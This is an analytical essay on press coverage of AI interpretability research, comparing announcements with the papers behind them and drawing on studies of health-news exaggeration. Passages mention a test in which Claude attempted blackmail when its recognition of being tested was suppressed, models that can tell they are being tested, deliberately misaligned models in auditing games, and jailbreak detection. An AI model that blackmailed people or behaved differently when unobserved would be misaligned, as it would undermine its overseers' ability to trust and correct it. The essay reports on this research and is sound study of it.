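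That summary is itself an example of a claim changing in a press release. The Oxford Martin School reported that a third of *articles* "were based on industry sources". A follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), gave 33% as industry's share of the *sources*. The Reuters Institute's page describes this as a plurality, the largest group but less than half, so "dominated", in the Oxford Martin School's headline, is a strong word for it.

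In a 2019 study, Brennen and colleagues searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI researchers with academic affiliations in each of the UK and the US. The 16% with ties to industry received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. A reporter covering Anthropic's interpretability work needs someone outside the company who can judge it, and that person may well work for another AI company.

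The gap has other possible explanations besides company publicity. Technology companies were hiring prominent academics, so some researchers may have been in the news before they had an industry job. The imbalance was also partly due to journalists' habit of naming the same people, since the ten most mentioned researchers in each country accounted for at least 70% of mentions.

Brennen and colleagues also interviewed UK technology journalists. One estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others regularly wrote them that way. Several at tabloids and online outlets had traffic targets. Some admitted reusing quotations from other articles or releases, much as GZERO did, though GZERO credited the Times.

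Companies are prominent in Brazilian news as well. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) used software to sort 3,560 articles from 13 outlets by topic. About 44% fell under the economy, including AI at work, and 23% under products, compared with 26% under society, which included elections, deepfakes and healthcare. The most common four-word phrase was "The New York Times", sometimes because an outlet had licensed a story from it. One newspaper's wording can therefore reach readers in other countries, as Kevin Roose's did when newspapers abroad reprinted his story.

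A company can set the news agenda without getting positive coverage. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that AI stories in North America put unusual emphasis on caution, though much of this difference disappears after accounting for how negative the region's news is in general. Coverage used to be more hopeful; Hernandes and Corsi cite an analysis of The New York Times from 1986 to 2016 that found an optimistic tone, alongside growing concern about losing control of AI. These studies show who supplies the news and what tone it takes, but none compared stories with the research behind them, so they don't show how often the news exaggerates.

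### What researchers remember going wrong

For *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), Smith, Nevarez and Zhu interviewed 12 researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. All 12 had concerns about at least one case of the media miscommunicating their work, although most were happy with some of their coverage. They traced the problems to press releases, interviews, media incentives and formats, and how stories spread online.

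Press releases caused problems even though researchers could usually proofread them. In one case, a university wrongly announced that the US Department of Defense had funded a project. The university withdrew the statement and the researcher told a reporter it was false, but the reporter published it anyway. Both the press office and the newsroom were at fault, but a coder who compared only the release with the story would have judged the story faithful to the release.

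Another researcher listed several findings in a release, but a blog based its headline on a minor one, that children wanted their parents to ask before posting about them online. The researcher considered the headline "technically true". Similarly, in 2025 the rhyming couplet, one vivid case study among many, became the main evidence that AI plans ahead.

Smith and colleagues didn't interview journalists or press officers, who might remember these cases differently. Researchers may also find it easier to recall a reporter's error than their own overstatement.

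### When software writes the story

AI now writes some of the later versions of a story. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran an AI detector on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in summer 2025. It flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. They report that flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely to contain claims that a model had made up. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. The articles covered all kinds of news, so the result doesn't show how well AI preserves the caveats in a scientific paper.

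One automated story about natural language autoencoders exaggerated Anthropic's claims, while another had a headline more restrained than Anthropic's own title. Glitchwire, which credited its article to an "AI Desk", wrote in its summary that Anthropic was "catching deceptive behavior before it reaches users". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had claimed only that the method helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour during an audit before release. The gentic.news page was labelled "AI-Generated" and had the headline *Anthropic Trains Claude to Translate Its Own Activations Into Text*, whereas Anthropic's title referred to turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

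### Blaming the company, the newsroom or nobody

Some critics mainly blame the companies. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach (2026) accepts that natural language autoencoders work but argues that Anthropic's "press release skips three structural problems". An essay in Tech Policy Press goes further, calling myth-making "a crucial aspect of the AI industry". It counts the "black box" among the myths, arguing that the term makes a difficulty with statistics sound like a mystery about a machine's ethics.

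Dubach's complaint fits a pattern in the earlier announcements. Anthropic did not mention in its 2024 post that the researchers had no reliable way to evaluate features, or in its 2025 post that circuit tracing had given satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. These were among the most damaging caveats in the papers. The motive for omitting them is harder to establish. The product claims and job advertisements show that Anthropic had commercial reasons to impress readers, but an enthusiastic writer, or one short of space, might leave out the same things. Anthropic also included caveats that a purely promotional post could have omitted, such as the high cost of finding the remaining features.

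Many of the researchers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed put more of the blame on what happens after publication. Bergmann, too, blames readers' misinterpretation for the idea that the J-space paper claimed Claude was conscious. IBM, which published his article, promoted it with its own bold claim that the research lets us understand how models think "and when we can trust them". An earlier IBM article, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, said researchers were watching Claude's processes "unfold in real time", although a person needed hours to analyse a short prompt.

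The charge that newsrooms strip out caveats only partly fits the 2024 coverage. On average, the four main stories kept half of the caveats in the company post. Reporters could have read the paper more closely, as Axios apparently did, but the company's post had already left out some of the paper's caveats.

There is a reasonable case that the coverage was mostly fair, though this view seems to lack a prominent defender, perhaps because accurate articles rarely prompt essays. In Time, Perrigo put "thinking" in quotation marks and wrote that Claude's planning contradicted conventional wisdom only "in at least some quarters". Some headlines were also careful. Darth Sahara's article about the J-space on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Внутри Claude обнаружили скрытое пространство для рассуждений* (2026), has a headline that ends with a statement that this is not proof of AI consciousness.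 The very long headline of Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026) included both the one-in-five success rate and the absence of false alarms in 100 trials. The page's short description was less careful and referred to an "eerie ability" of AI systems to sense what is happening in their own minds.

A newsroom can also weaken a company's claim by attributing it properly. In May 2024, Axios reported that Anthropic had published "what it called" the first ever detailed look inside a production-grade model. VentureBeat attributed the same claim to the scientific paper. The law firm blog Data Privacy and Security Insider stated it as fact, in a sentence that didn't attribute it to the company.

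## Were later negative results reported as widely?

Later negative results were probably reported less widely, although nobody has measured this properly for interpretability. Google DeepMind published a prominent negative result about sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and a web search for it found forum posts, podcast readings and papers but no news stories. In health research, where the coverage has been counted, newspapers clearly prefer initial, positive findings. The negative interpretability results were also narrower than some critics made them sound.

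### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. Their interpretability team at DeepMind had put a lot of work into SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, the technique should already do something that simpler methods couldn't.

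The simpler method was a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight for each number in an activation:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

A high score means "harmful". An SAE probe uses the strengths of a few features instead of the raw activation $\mathbf{x}$. The researchers expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental quirks of its training data.

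They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. They measured the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature did much worse, even on the training data. About 20 features together handled familiar prompts well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

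Part of the trouble was that the SAE had lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The SAE did help in one way. Its feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, a shortcut any probe could have learned. The team fixed this before the comparison, so the linear probe's success was partly due to the SAE.

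The team gave basic SAE research lower priority "for the moment" but kept SAEs as a tool. It based the decision on several results, including AxBench's on steering. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could match SAEs at jobs such as spotting poor-quality data. Their earlier results had been more encouraging. They wrote in the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that the improvements disappeared whenever they found a strong method to compare with SAEs.

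### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the probing test didn't address the main claims about SAEs. In an exchange about DeepMind's post, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe. Someone who already has labelled examples of harmful requests doesn't need a method for discovering unknown concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model might use a concept slightly different from the human one, so an SAE could find the model's concept correctly and still do worse than the probe.

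A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so failing at it "is still a knock against SAEs". I find both points convincing. The result is good evidence against using SAEs as classifiers, but much weaker evidence about whether they help researchers discover things they weren't looking for.

Marks also conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts probably did have "a big update to make". His own evidence had weakened too. SAEs had looked useful in an auditing game, in which investigators try to find a flaw that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model. But searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative.

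### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each SAE, they picked 100 features at random and had another language model describe them. That model then used each description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature.

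The random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Both did much better than a control in which a word entered the model as different random numbers every time it appeared.

A random network can score well because text already has structure before the network processes it. Suppose an input is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists the few ingredients that are present and $D$ holds a direction for each. Multiplying by a table of random weights $W$ gives

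$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

A random network keeps the components of its input and changes only their directions. If the word "bridge" always enters as the same numbers, the network transforms them in much the same way each time, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a "bridge" pattern in a model that has learned nothing about bridges.

This weakens some of the 2024 evidence, because Templeton and colleagues also used a language model to score how well descriptions predicted when features were active. It doesn't account for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, because nothing in a random network would link those.

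Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models tended to respond to a wider range of words, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The usual scores did not capture this difference. An early version of the paper suggested that SAEs offer "limited insights" into what a model has learned to compute, but the current version attributes the result to the scores and states that it "does not imply" that SAEs fail on real models.

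### What 2026 added

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported a harsher result for SAEs. It tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features, whereas researchers don't know the true features in Claude. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced it, though real activations may behave differently from artificial data. The February abstract gave the 9% figure for SAEs in general, and the later conference abstract limited the finding to three of the four designs.

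The case for looking inside models has recovered more than the case for SAEs. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, began his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* by praising Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that AI agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The agents could succeed without the model's training data, which the search method in Marks's auditing game had needed. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the sceptical work on probing, was one of the study's lead researchers. Natural language autoencoders aren't SAEs, though, so their success supports auditing a model's activations more than it supports the 2024 method.

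Researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, have questioned whether SAEs are needed at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition and that most neurons make sense without an SAE. A companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues' *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), describes neurons as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. If the Goodfire researchers are right, interpretability has better prospects than the sceptics thought, but the work on SAEs was partly unnecessary.

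### Two public criticisms

The broadest criticism came in May 2025, when Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers shouldn't expect to explain AI models neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather molecule by molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything, including the rare cases where safety problems often arise. They also listed methods that had disappointed, such as saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image matter to a model. The maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers.

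The argument about size is strongest against the hope of explaining a whole model. An explanation of one decision can be short, and even a partial explanation can be useful, as the question-mark feature was. Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote that no interpretability finding had "stood the test of time", which is too sweeping. They recommend representation engineering, which studies broad patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has worked on that method, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives.

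One reader replied that the two approaches overlap. In a small language model trained on Marcus Aurelius, the reader's team found that 13 of 15 features had almost no effect on their own. Some groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature.

The essay also exists in two versions. The one on the AI Frontiers website correctly says that the researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, but the newsletter version says that DeepMind gave lower priority to "its work on mechanistic interpretability", a much larger retreat than the team had announced.

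Nanda's criticism was more limited. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that interpretability couldn't provide highly reliable protection against AI systems far more capable than people, because current tools make errors and miss things, and proving that a model has no mechanism for deception is very hard. He doubted that testing a model's behaviour would be reliable enough either, and recommended using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

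Some commenters agreed that the field had overemphasised interpretability for years. Another answered that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. The objection was that a part that seems understood could still carry hidden information in its exact values, and that nobody is close to 99.9%. Another commenter pointed out that companies train models to sound friendly, so a model's activations may be more reliable evidence than its answers. Nanda accepted this in principle.

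Nanda wrote the post partly in response to an essay by Dario Amodei. He later added a correction, saying that he had meant to refute the claim that interpretability was the *only* reliable way to detect deception, and that Amodei had not explicitly claimed this.

### What did the press do?

A web search for the title of DeepMind's post returned 18 results, none from a news outlet. They were forum copies, podcast readings such as the one on Buzzsprout, aggregators and research papers. A search for the title of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay returned 19 results, none from an established news outlet.

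These searches could easily have missed a story that described the work without giving its title. They didn't include the archives of the New York Times, Time, Wired or VentureBeat, or a search for coverage of the random-network study. They therefore can't show that the outlets that ran the 2024 stories ignored the later results.

A third search, of a collection of recent news for negative results about SAEs, returned nine items. The only news stories among them were about Cammarata's positive claim. He announced it on 15 October 2026, and two Chinese technology outlets covered it the next day. The headline of 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, attributes to him the claim that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. In his essay, the figure of 99–100% applies to the last layer of one improved image model. DeepTech深科技 (2026) asked in its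 headline, *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？*, whether AI was about to crack its own black box, and put the share of explainable neurons at 90%. The collection covered only recent weeks, so it couldn't have contained stories about DeepMind's post from March 2025.

The difference may have had more to do with how the results were presented than with editors' tastes. DeepMind's researchers wrote their post for other specialists and called it a list of "snippets" that they hadn't thought suitable for a paper. The 2024 results came with a company post, interviews and a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Negative views did reach some people outside the field. Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast by telling listeners that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

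### How health news treats corrections

In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (2017), Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues followed 4,723 studies that linked diseases to genes, habits and other factors. Newspapers had covered 156 of them. The researchers compared each covered study with a later meta-analysis, which combines all the available results on a question.

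| | First study of a question | Later studies |
|---|---|---|
| Share that newspapers covered | 13.1% | 2.4% |
| Covered studies that found no effect | 0 of 53 | 14 of 103 |
| Covered studies that the meta-analysis confirmed | 34% | 56% |

In the full set, 174 of the first studies found no effect, and newspapers covered none of them. The preference for first studies came almost entirely from subjects such as genetics and brain imaging. For habits that readers can change, such as smoking or diet, newspapers covered first and later studies at similar rates.

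Overall, the meta-analyses confirmed 49% of the covered findings. Newspapers had published 234 articles about 35 first findings that the meta-analyses didn't confirm, and only four articles reported that such a finding had failed. All four were about a 2003 study that linked a gene to depression after stressful events. Newspapers had published 50 articles about that study but covered none of the 11 later studies that failed to reproduce its result.

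The share of findings confirmed depends partly on how Dumas-Mallet and colleagues counted. They treated a finding as unconfirmed if its effect was more than twice as large as in the meta-analysis, even when the effect was real, which lowers the share. But when a study reported several links, they checked only the most statistically convincing one, which they think probably made the share too high. They also searched only the month after each study appeared, so they would have missed corrections in later feature articles. Gonon, Konsman and colleagues, an overlapping team, had already found a similar pattern in research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* (2012), they examined the ten studies from the 1990s with the most press coverage. Seven were first studies, and later research refuted or greatly weakened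 the findings of all seven.

Interpretability fits this pattern only loosely. DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for a different task rather than trying to repeat Anthropic's experiments, so a newspaper that had accurately reported the discovery of features in Claude had nothing to retract.

### Exaggerated at the time, or revised later?

A claim is exaggerated if it goes beyond the evidence available at the time. Reporting a reasonable claim that later turns out to be wrong isn't necessarily careless.

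| Claim or judgement in 2024 | Evidence at the time | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The techniques "can provide" a test set for safety | The paper called this a hope and attached a condition | SAE probes did worse than linear probes on harmful requests | Exaggerated from the start |
| Features are easier to interpret than neurons | Better average scores for 100 random features than for 100 random neurons | Random networks can get similar scores, and neurons may be clearer than people thought | Reasonable, but now weaker |
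| SAEs deserved a large research effort | They had just worked on a large commercial model | Simple methods matched or beat them at several jobs | A reasonable bet that DeepMind later revised |

The safety claim was an exaggeration in May 2024, and it would have been even if DeepMind's SAE probes had later performed better. Templeton and colleagues' comparison with neurons was fair at the time, and reporters who repeated it accurately couldn't have known what Heap and colleagues would find eight months later. But those reporters could have told readers that this was an early result, as the paper did.

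## Would more careful announcements lose coverage or inform readers better?

More careful announcements probably wouldn't lose much coverage and would probably leave readers with more realistic beliefs. The evidence for both conclusions comes from studies of health news. In the best test of the effect on coverage, researchers suggested changes to press releases before they went out and saw no clear loss, though they could have missed a modest one. No similar trial of AI announcements seems to exist.

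### A trial that reworded press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine UK press offices at universities, journals and funders. From September 2016, the offices sent the researchers their health-related releases just before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups, without telling the press office which, and analysed 312 releases.

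| Group | Releases | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 89 | Swap an unimportant word, such as "drink" for "beverage" |
| Wording | 64 | Match the headline and main claims to the evidence |
| Statement | 79 | Add a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect |
| Both | 80 | Make both changes |

Matching the wording to the evidence could weaken or strengthen a claim. For a study that had only observed a correlation, the researchers suggested cautious wording, such as "drinking wine may increase cancer risk". For an experiment, they suggested a direct claim or kept one that was already there. Nearly three quarters of the releases were about observational studies, and in those the added sentence was a caveat.

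Press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The researchers suggested rewording the main claim in 59 releases, and the offices did so in 35. They were less willing to change headlines, accepting 9 of 22 suggestions. They added 66 of the 111 suggested sentences about cause and effect.

Two coders who didn't know the groups then read each of 2,257 news items:

| Outcome | Suggestion v no suggestion (randomised) | Final release had the feature v did not (not randomised) |
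|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% v 52% | 60% v 32% |
| Story's main claim matched the evidence | 62% v 60% | 67% v 39% |
| Story had a sentence on cause and effect | 15% v 10% | 20% v under 1% |
| Release got coverage, by wording | 55% v 55% | 58–60% in both groups |
| Release got coverage, by sentence on cause and effect | 53% v 56% | 66% v 52% |

In the randomised comparison, the only statistically significant result was for headlines in the group with both suggestions. In that group, 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49–52% in the other three groups.

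The randomised comparison had little chance of finding a larger difference, because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many press offices had already written carefully, and others rejected the suggestions. In the final releases, 91% of main claims matched the evidence in the groups given wording suggestions, compared with 82% in the other groups. The sentence on cause and effect appeared in 40% and 17% of releases respectively, a gap of 23 percentage points. If including this sentence in a release makes a story about 20 points more likely to have one, as the right-hand column suggests, the randomised groups should differ by 0.23 × 20, or about 5 points. Adams and colleagues observed that difference, but it is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

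The right-hand column shows bigger differences, but nobody randomised those groups. A press office that writes careful releases may also pick more newsworthy studies, which could explain why releases with the sentence got more coverage. Adding caveats in the hope of extra publicity would therefore be rash.

Coverage was 55% in each of the randomised wording groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.7 to 1.3, and 0.7 would mean a fall from 55% to about 46%. The result does fit the earlier observational studies, in which exaggerated releases had no consistent advantage.

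Adams and colleagues tested only claims about cause and effect, so it's hard to say how far their results carry over to AI companies. Reporters already follow Anthropic closely, so the company might lose even less coverage by putting a modest headline on a post. But interpretability has no obvious use for most readers, so editors may care more about words like "mind" than health editors do about "causes".

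### What careful wording does to readers

Caveats that get into a story might bore its readers. Lewis Bott and colleagues studied this in a 2019 paper, *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. According to Adams and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, caveats led readers to rate the researchers as less confident but didn't reduce interest. This is encouraging, though readers who find a story interesting might still not choose it on a crowded page. People may also tolerate caveats about their health more than caveats about a chatbot.

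Spin can have a large effect on what readers believe about a treatment. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues tested this in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019). They took 30 stories about studies that had attracted a lot of attention, all with spin in both the headline and the text, and rewrote each one without the spin. In three trials of 300 people each, members of an online patient community read one version of one story and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

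| Subject of the stories | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0–2.3) |
| Early trials without random groups | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0–2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4–3.2) |

Ordinary editing would probably achieve less than this. When several stories covered the same study, the researchers picked the one with the most spin, and their rewrites both removed spin and added cautions. The readers were mostly women and mostly over 50. The researchers emailed 80,763 people to get 900 completed responses.

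Even the rewritten stories left readers optimistic. Those about animal and laboratory studies included a standard caution that fewer than 1% of drugs tested this way are approved for patients, but readers still gave the treatments 5.8 out of 10.

Boutron and colleagues measured optimism about drugs, which has no exact equivalent in AI news, but a trial on AI stories could directly measure how accurately readers understood them. Researchers could give each reader one of two versions of a story about the J-space blackmail test, one with the word "scheming" and one without. They could then ask how often Claude attempted blackmail in the ordinary runs, where it never did. If readers of the "scheming" version guessed much higher, that would be good evidence that the wording had misled them.

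### Changes companies could make

The easiest improvement is to state the main limit near the top of the post. In its 2025 post, Anthropic could have told reporters in one early sentence that circuit tracing worked one time in four.

Many reporters would still have left the caveat out. In the health trial, when a press release included a sentence about cause and effect, only a fifth of the stories included a similar one. Careful wording in the main claim was kept more often, so it may help to put the limit in the claim itself. The caveat is harder to drop from "We found Claude planning its rhymes in about half of the poems we studied" than from an announcement that says "Claude plans ahead" and gives the caveat ten paragraphs later.

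The press officers in *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* wanted releases to include caveats but cared less about where they appeared, even though journalists often point out that few people finish a story. They also saw quotation marks as a place for "non-facts and elaboration". Readers may not make that distinction, so putting "thoughts" in quotation marks in a headline may do less to prevent misreading than an editor hopes.

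A second proposal, from Goldacre (2014) in *Preventing bad reporting on health research*, is that every academic press release should name the press officers and researchers responsible for it, so that exaggerating would damage their reputations. He also wanted papers to link to their press releases, and journals to publish criticism of releases as they do of papers. He thought a public ranking of the worst offenders might change behaviour, but said someone would have to test this.

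Anthropic's posts are public and appear alongside the papers, so they meet part of Goldacre's standard. But they have no byline, and there is no journal to publish complaints about them. The company could name the researchers who approved each post and keep a dated list of corrections at the bottom. This would take little effort, and readers could tell whether the researchers had agreed to wording such as "can provide" a test set for safety.

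Naming researchers won't restrain those who do the exaggerating. Joshua Batson went further than the paper in a VentureBeat interview he gave under his own name. In the New Zealand Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media's exaggerated reporting of health findings* (2014), Fiona Fox, chief executive of the UK Science Media Centre, described press officers battling "the occasional over-excited academic" who insists on a historic breakthrough. The announcement should therefore name the press officer too, as Goldacre suggested.

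### Would outside experts help?

Anthropic invited commentaries on the J-space paper, which is better than announcing a result with no outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache italicized their discussion of findings made after their first draft, so readers can see what the later results changed, which few press releases show as clearly.

The commentaries may not have made the news more cautious, since the two neuroscientists made bolder claims than Anthropic did. It might work better if an outside body chose at least one of the commentators and Anthropic quoted that person's main reservation in the post, where a reporter on a deadline would see it.

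An independent expert quoted in a news story may know little more than the reporter. Jacob Andreas had seen only a summary of the 2024 work when he commented on it for the New York Times. Giving experts the full paper a few days early would help more than quoting another expert. Expert comment also doesn't guarantee balance. Boutron and colleagues had to change or delete comments from an investigator or expert in 18 of their 30 health stories to remove the spin.

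### Can software catch exaggeration?

Software can point an editor to sentences worth checking, but in published tests it hasn't been reliable enough to declare a post exaggerated. In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) used 663 pairs of papers and releases from the British health studies. For most of these, a program had to decide whether the release's main claim was stronger than the paper's, weaker or about the same. Their best system rated the strength of each claim separately and then compared the ratings. It scored 0.61 on F1, where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and missed cases lower the score. It had most trouble with direct causal claims, which matter most.

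AI stories may need such checks more than health stories. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* found that news stories and tweets expressed more certainty than the original paper for 43.5% of computer science findings, compared with 29.1% in medicine. They exaggerated how general the findings were somewhat less often in computer science. But the people who labelled the computer science examples agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (0.15 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so a program that checks for these distortions can't be very accurate.

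*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses exaggeration in research papers themselves, which comparing a news story with its paper would miss. The system takes a claim from the abstract or introduction of a machine-learning paper, finds the supporting evidence in the rest of the paper and scores how far the claim goes beyond it. In one example, a claim worded "we formally prove" scored 0.85 because the evidence was only experimental, while a version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The best model's agreement with the reference scores was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. The reference scores came from eight other language models, and two people checked a sample of only 30 claims.

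General-purpose chatbots can be good at detecting spin and still be influenced by it. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials with spin and 30 matching versions without it. On average, the models identified spin correctly 67% of the time, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so 97% of the time. But when asked how beneficial the treatment was, every model was influenced more by the spin than human experts had been. The models also repeated the spin in plain-language summaries, so news sites that publish machine-written stories could spread it too.

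High accuracy can be misleading too. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) used small open models to check whether a trial's reported outcome matched its planned one. The best combination was right 90% of the time, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right 79% of the time. About one in ten of the models' explanations contained something made up.

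The most useful idea for AI announcements may come from Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*. They asked a model whether cancer trials had succeeded, first showing it only the conclusions and then the title and full abstract. If the model changed its answer from yes to no, the conclusions might be misleading. The method flagged 10 of 250 trials. In six, the conclusions didn't mention the main outcome, but two of the 10 were false alarms in which the model had confused the treatment with the comparison.

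An editor could do the same with a company post and its paper. If the editor asked how often circuit tracing gives a satisfying explanation, a model that had read only Anthropic's 2025 post couldn't give a figure, but with the paper it should answer about a quarter of the time. This would expose a missing caveat, which a program that compares matching sentences can't find. Koechli and colleagues don't think their method is suitable for use without human checks. All of these tests used models well behind today's best, so current ones may do better, but someone would still have to decide which omissions matter.

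### Three headlines for one experiment

Matching a headline to the evidence takes more than adding "may". Here are three invented headlines for the experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets:

- Too weak: "Rhyming may be linked to activity inside an AI model"
- Matched: "One Anthropic AI model sometimes picks a rhyme before writing the line"
- Too strong: "AI secretly plans its answers in advance, scientists prove"

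The researchers changed the features for the rhyming word, and the end of the line changed. Under the scheme that Adams and colleagues used, an experiment like this justifies a direct claim, but "may be linked" in the weak headline suggests that the researchers had only noticed a correlation. "Activity" is also too vague, because it leaves out the timing, which was the surprising part.

In the matched headline, "one Anthropic AI model" limits the claim to the model tested and identifies its developer. "Sometimes" is needed because the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems. "Picks" is a mental word, but a mild one that fits the evidence that the model had candidate words ready and that changing them changed the ending. "A rhyme" specifies what the model picked, so readers are less likely to imagine that it planned a whole argument, and "before writing the line" gives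 the timing that the experiments at the line break support.

Only "in advance" is fair in the strong headline. "AI" generalizes from one model to all of them. "Secretly" implies that the model was hiding something, and "its answers" extends a finding about a rhyming word to everything a chatbot says. "Scientists" omits that they work for the company that makes the model, and "prove" leaves no room for doubt about an experiment whose methods often fail.

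### The case for vivid publicity

People have to notice a problem before they'll work on it or fund that work. If interpretability could help make AI safer, a demonstration that brings in a few good researchers might do more good than a careful post that nobody reads. Golden Gate Claude prompted Louapre's experiments, and Anthropic used its 2024 post to recruit. These examples suggest that publicity can help, but they don't show how many people or how much money it attracted, or whether a plainer announcement would have done as well.

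Peter Griffin, manager of the New Zealand Science Media Centre, wrote that journalists need an obvious news hook. His Australian counterpart, Susannah Eliott, added that a reporter with no science background struggles when given a "turgid academic paper" and no press release. If a company hedged every sentence of its announcement, reporters might rely instead on social media posts and other outlets' stories, which have fewer caveats.

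Too much caution can also mislead. If an announcement says that every result "may" be true, readers can't tell which claims were tested and which are guesses. Vague wording can also hide a risk. A company could write that Claude "may behave unexpectedly in some test conditions", and nobody would object. The company would be more accurate, and would alarm readers much more, if it wrote that Claude sometimes attempted blackmail once researchers had suppressed its signs of recognising a test.

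These are good arguments for being vivid and specific, but they don't justify claiming more than the evidence shows. The carrot couplet would be a good hook without the word "secretly", and Golden Gate Claude was entertaining partly because users could see it fail. A striking example can mislead even when every word is true, because readers will assume it's typical. Anthropic could have kept the France example in its J-space post and said how often such swaps failed.
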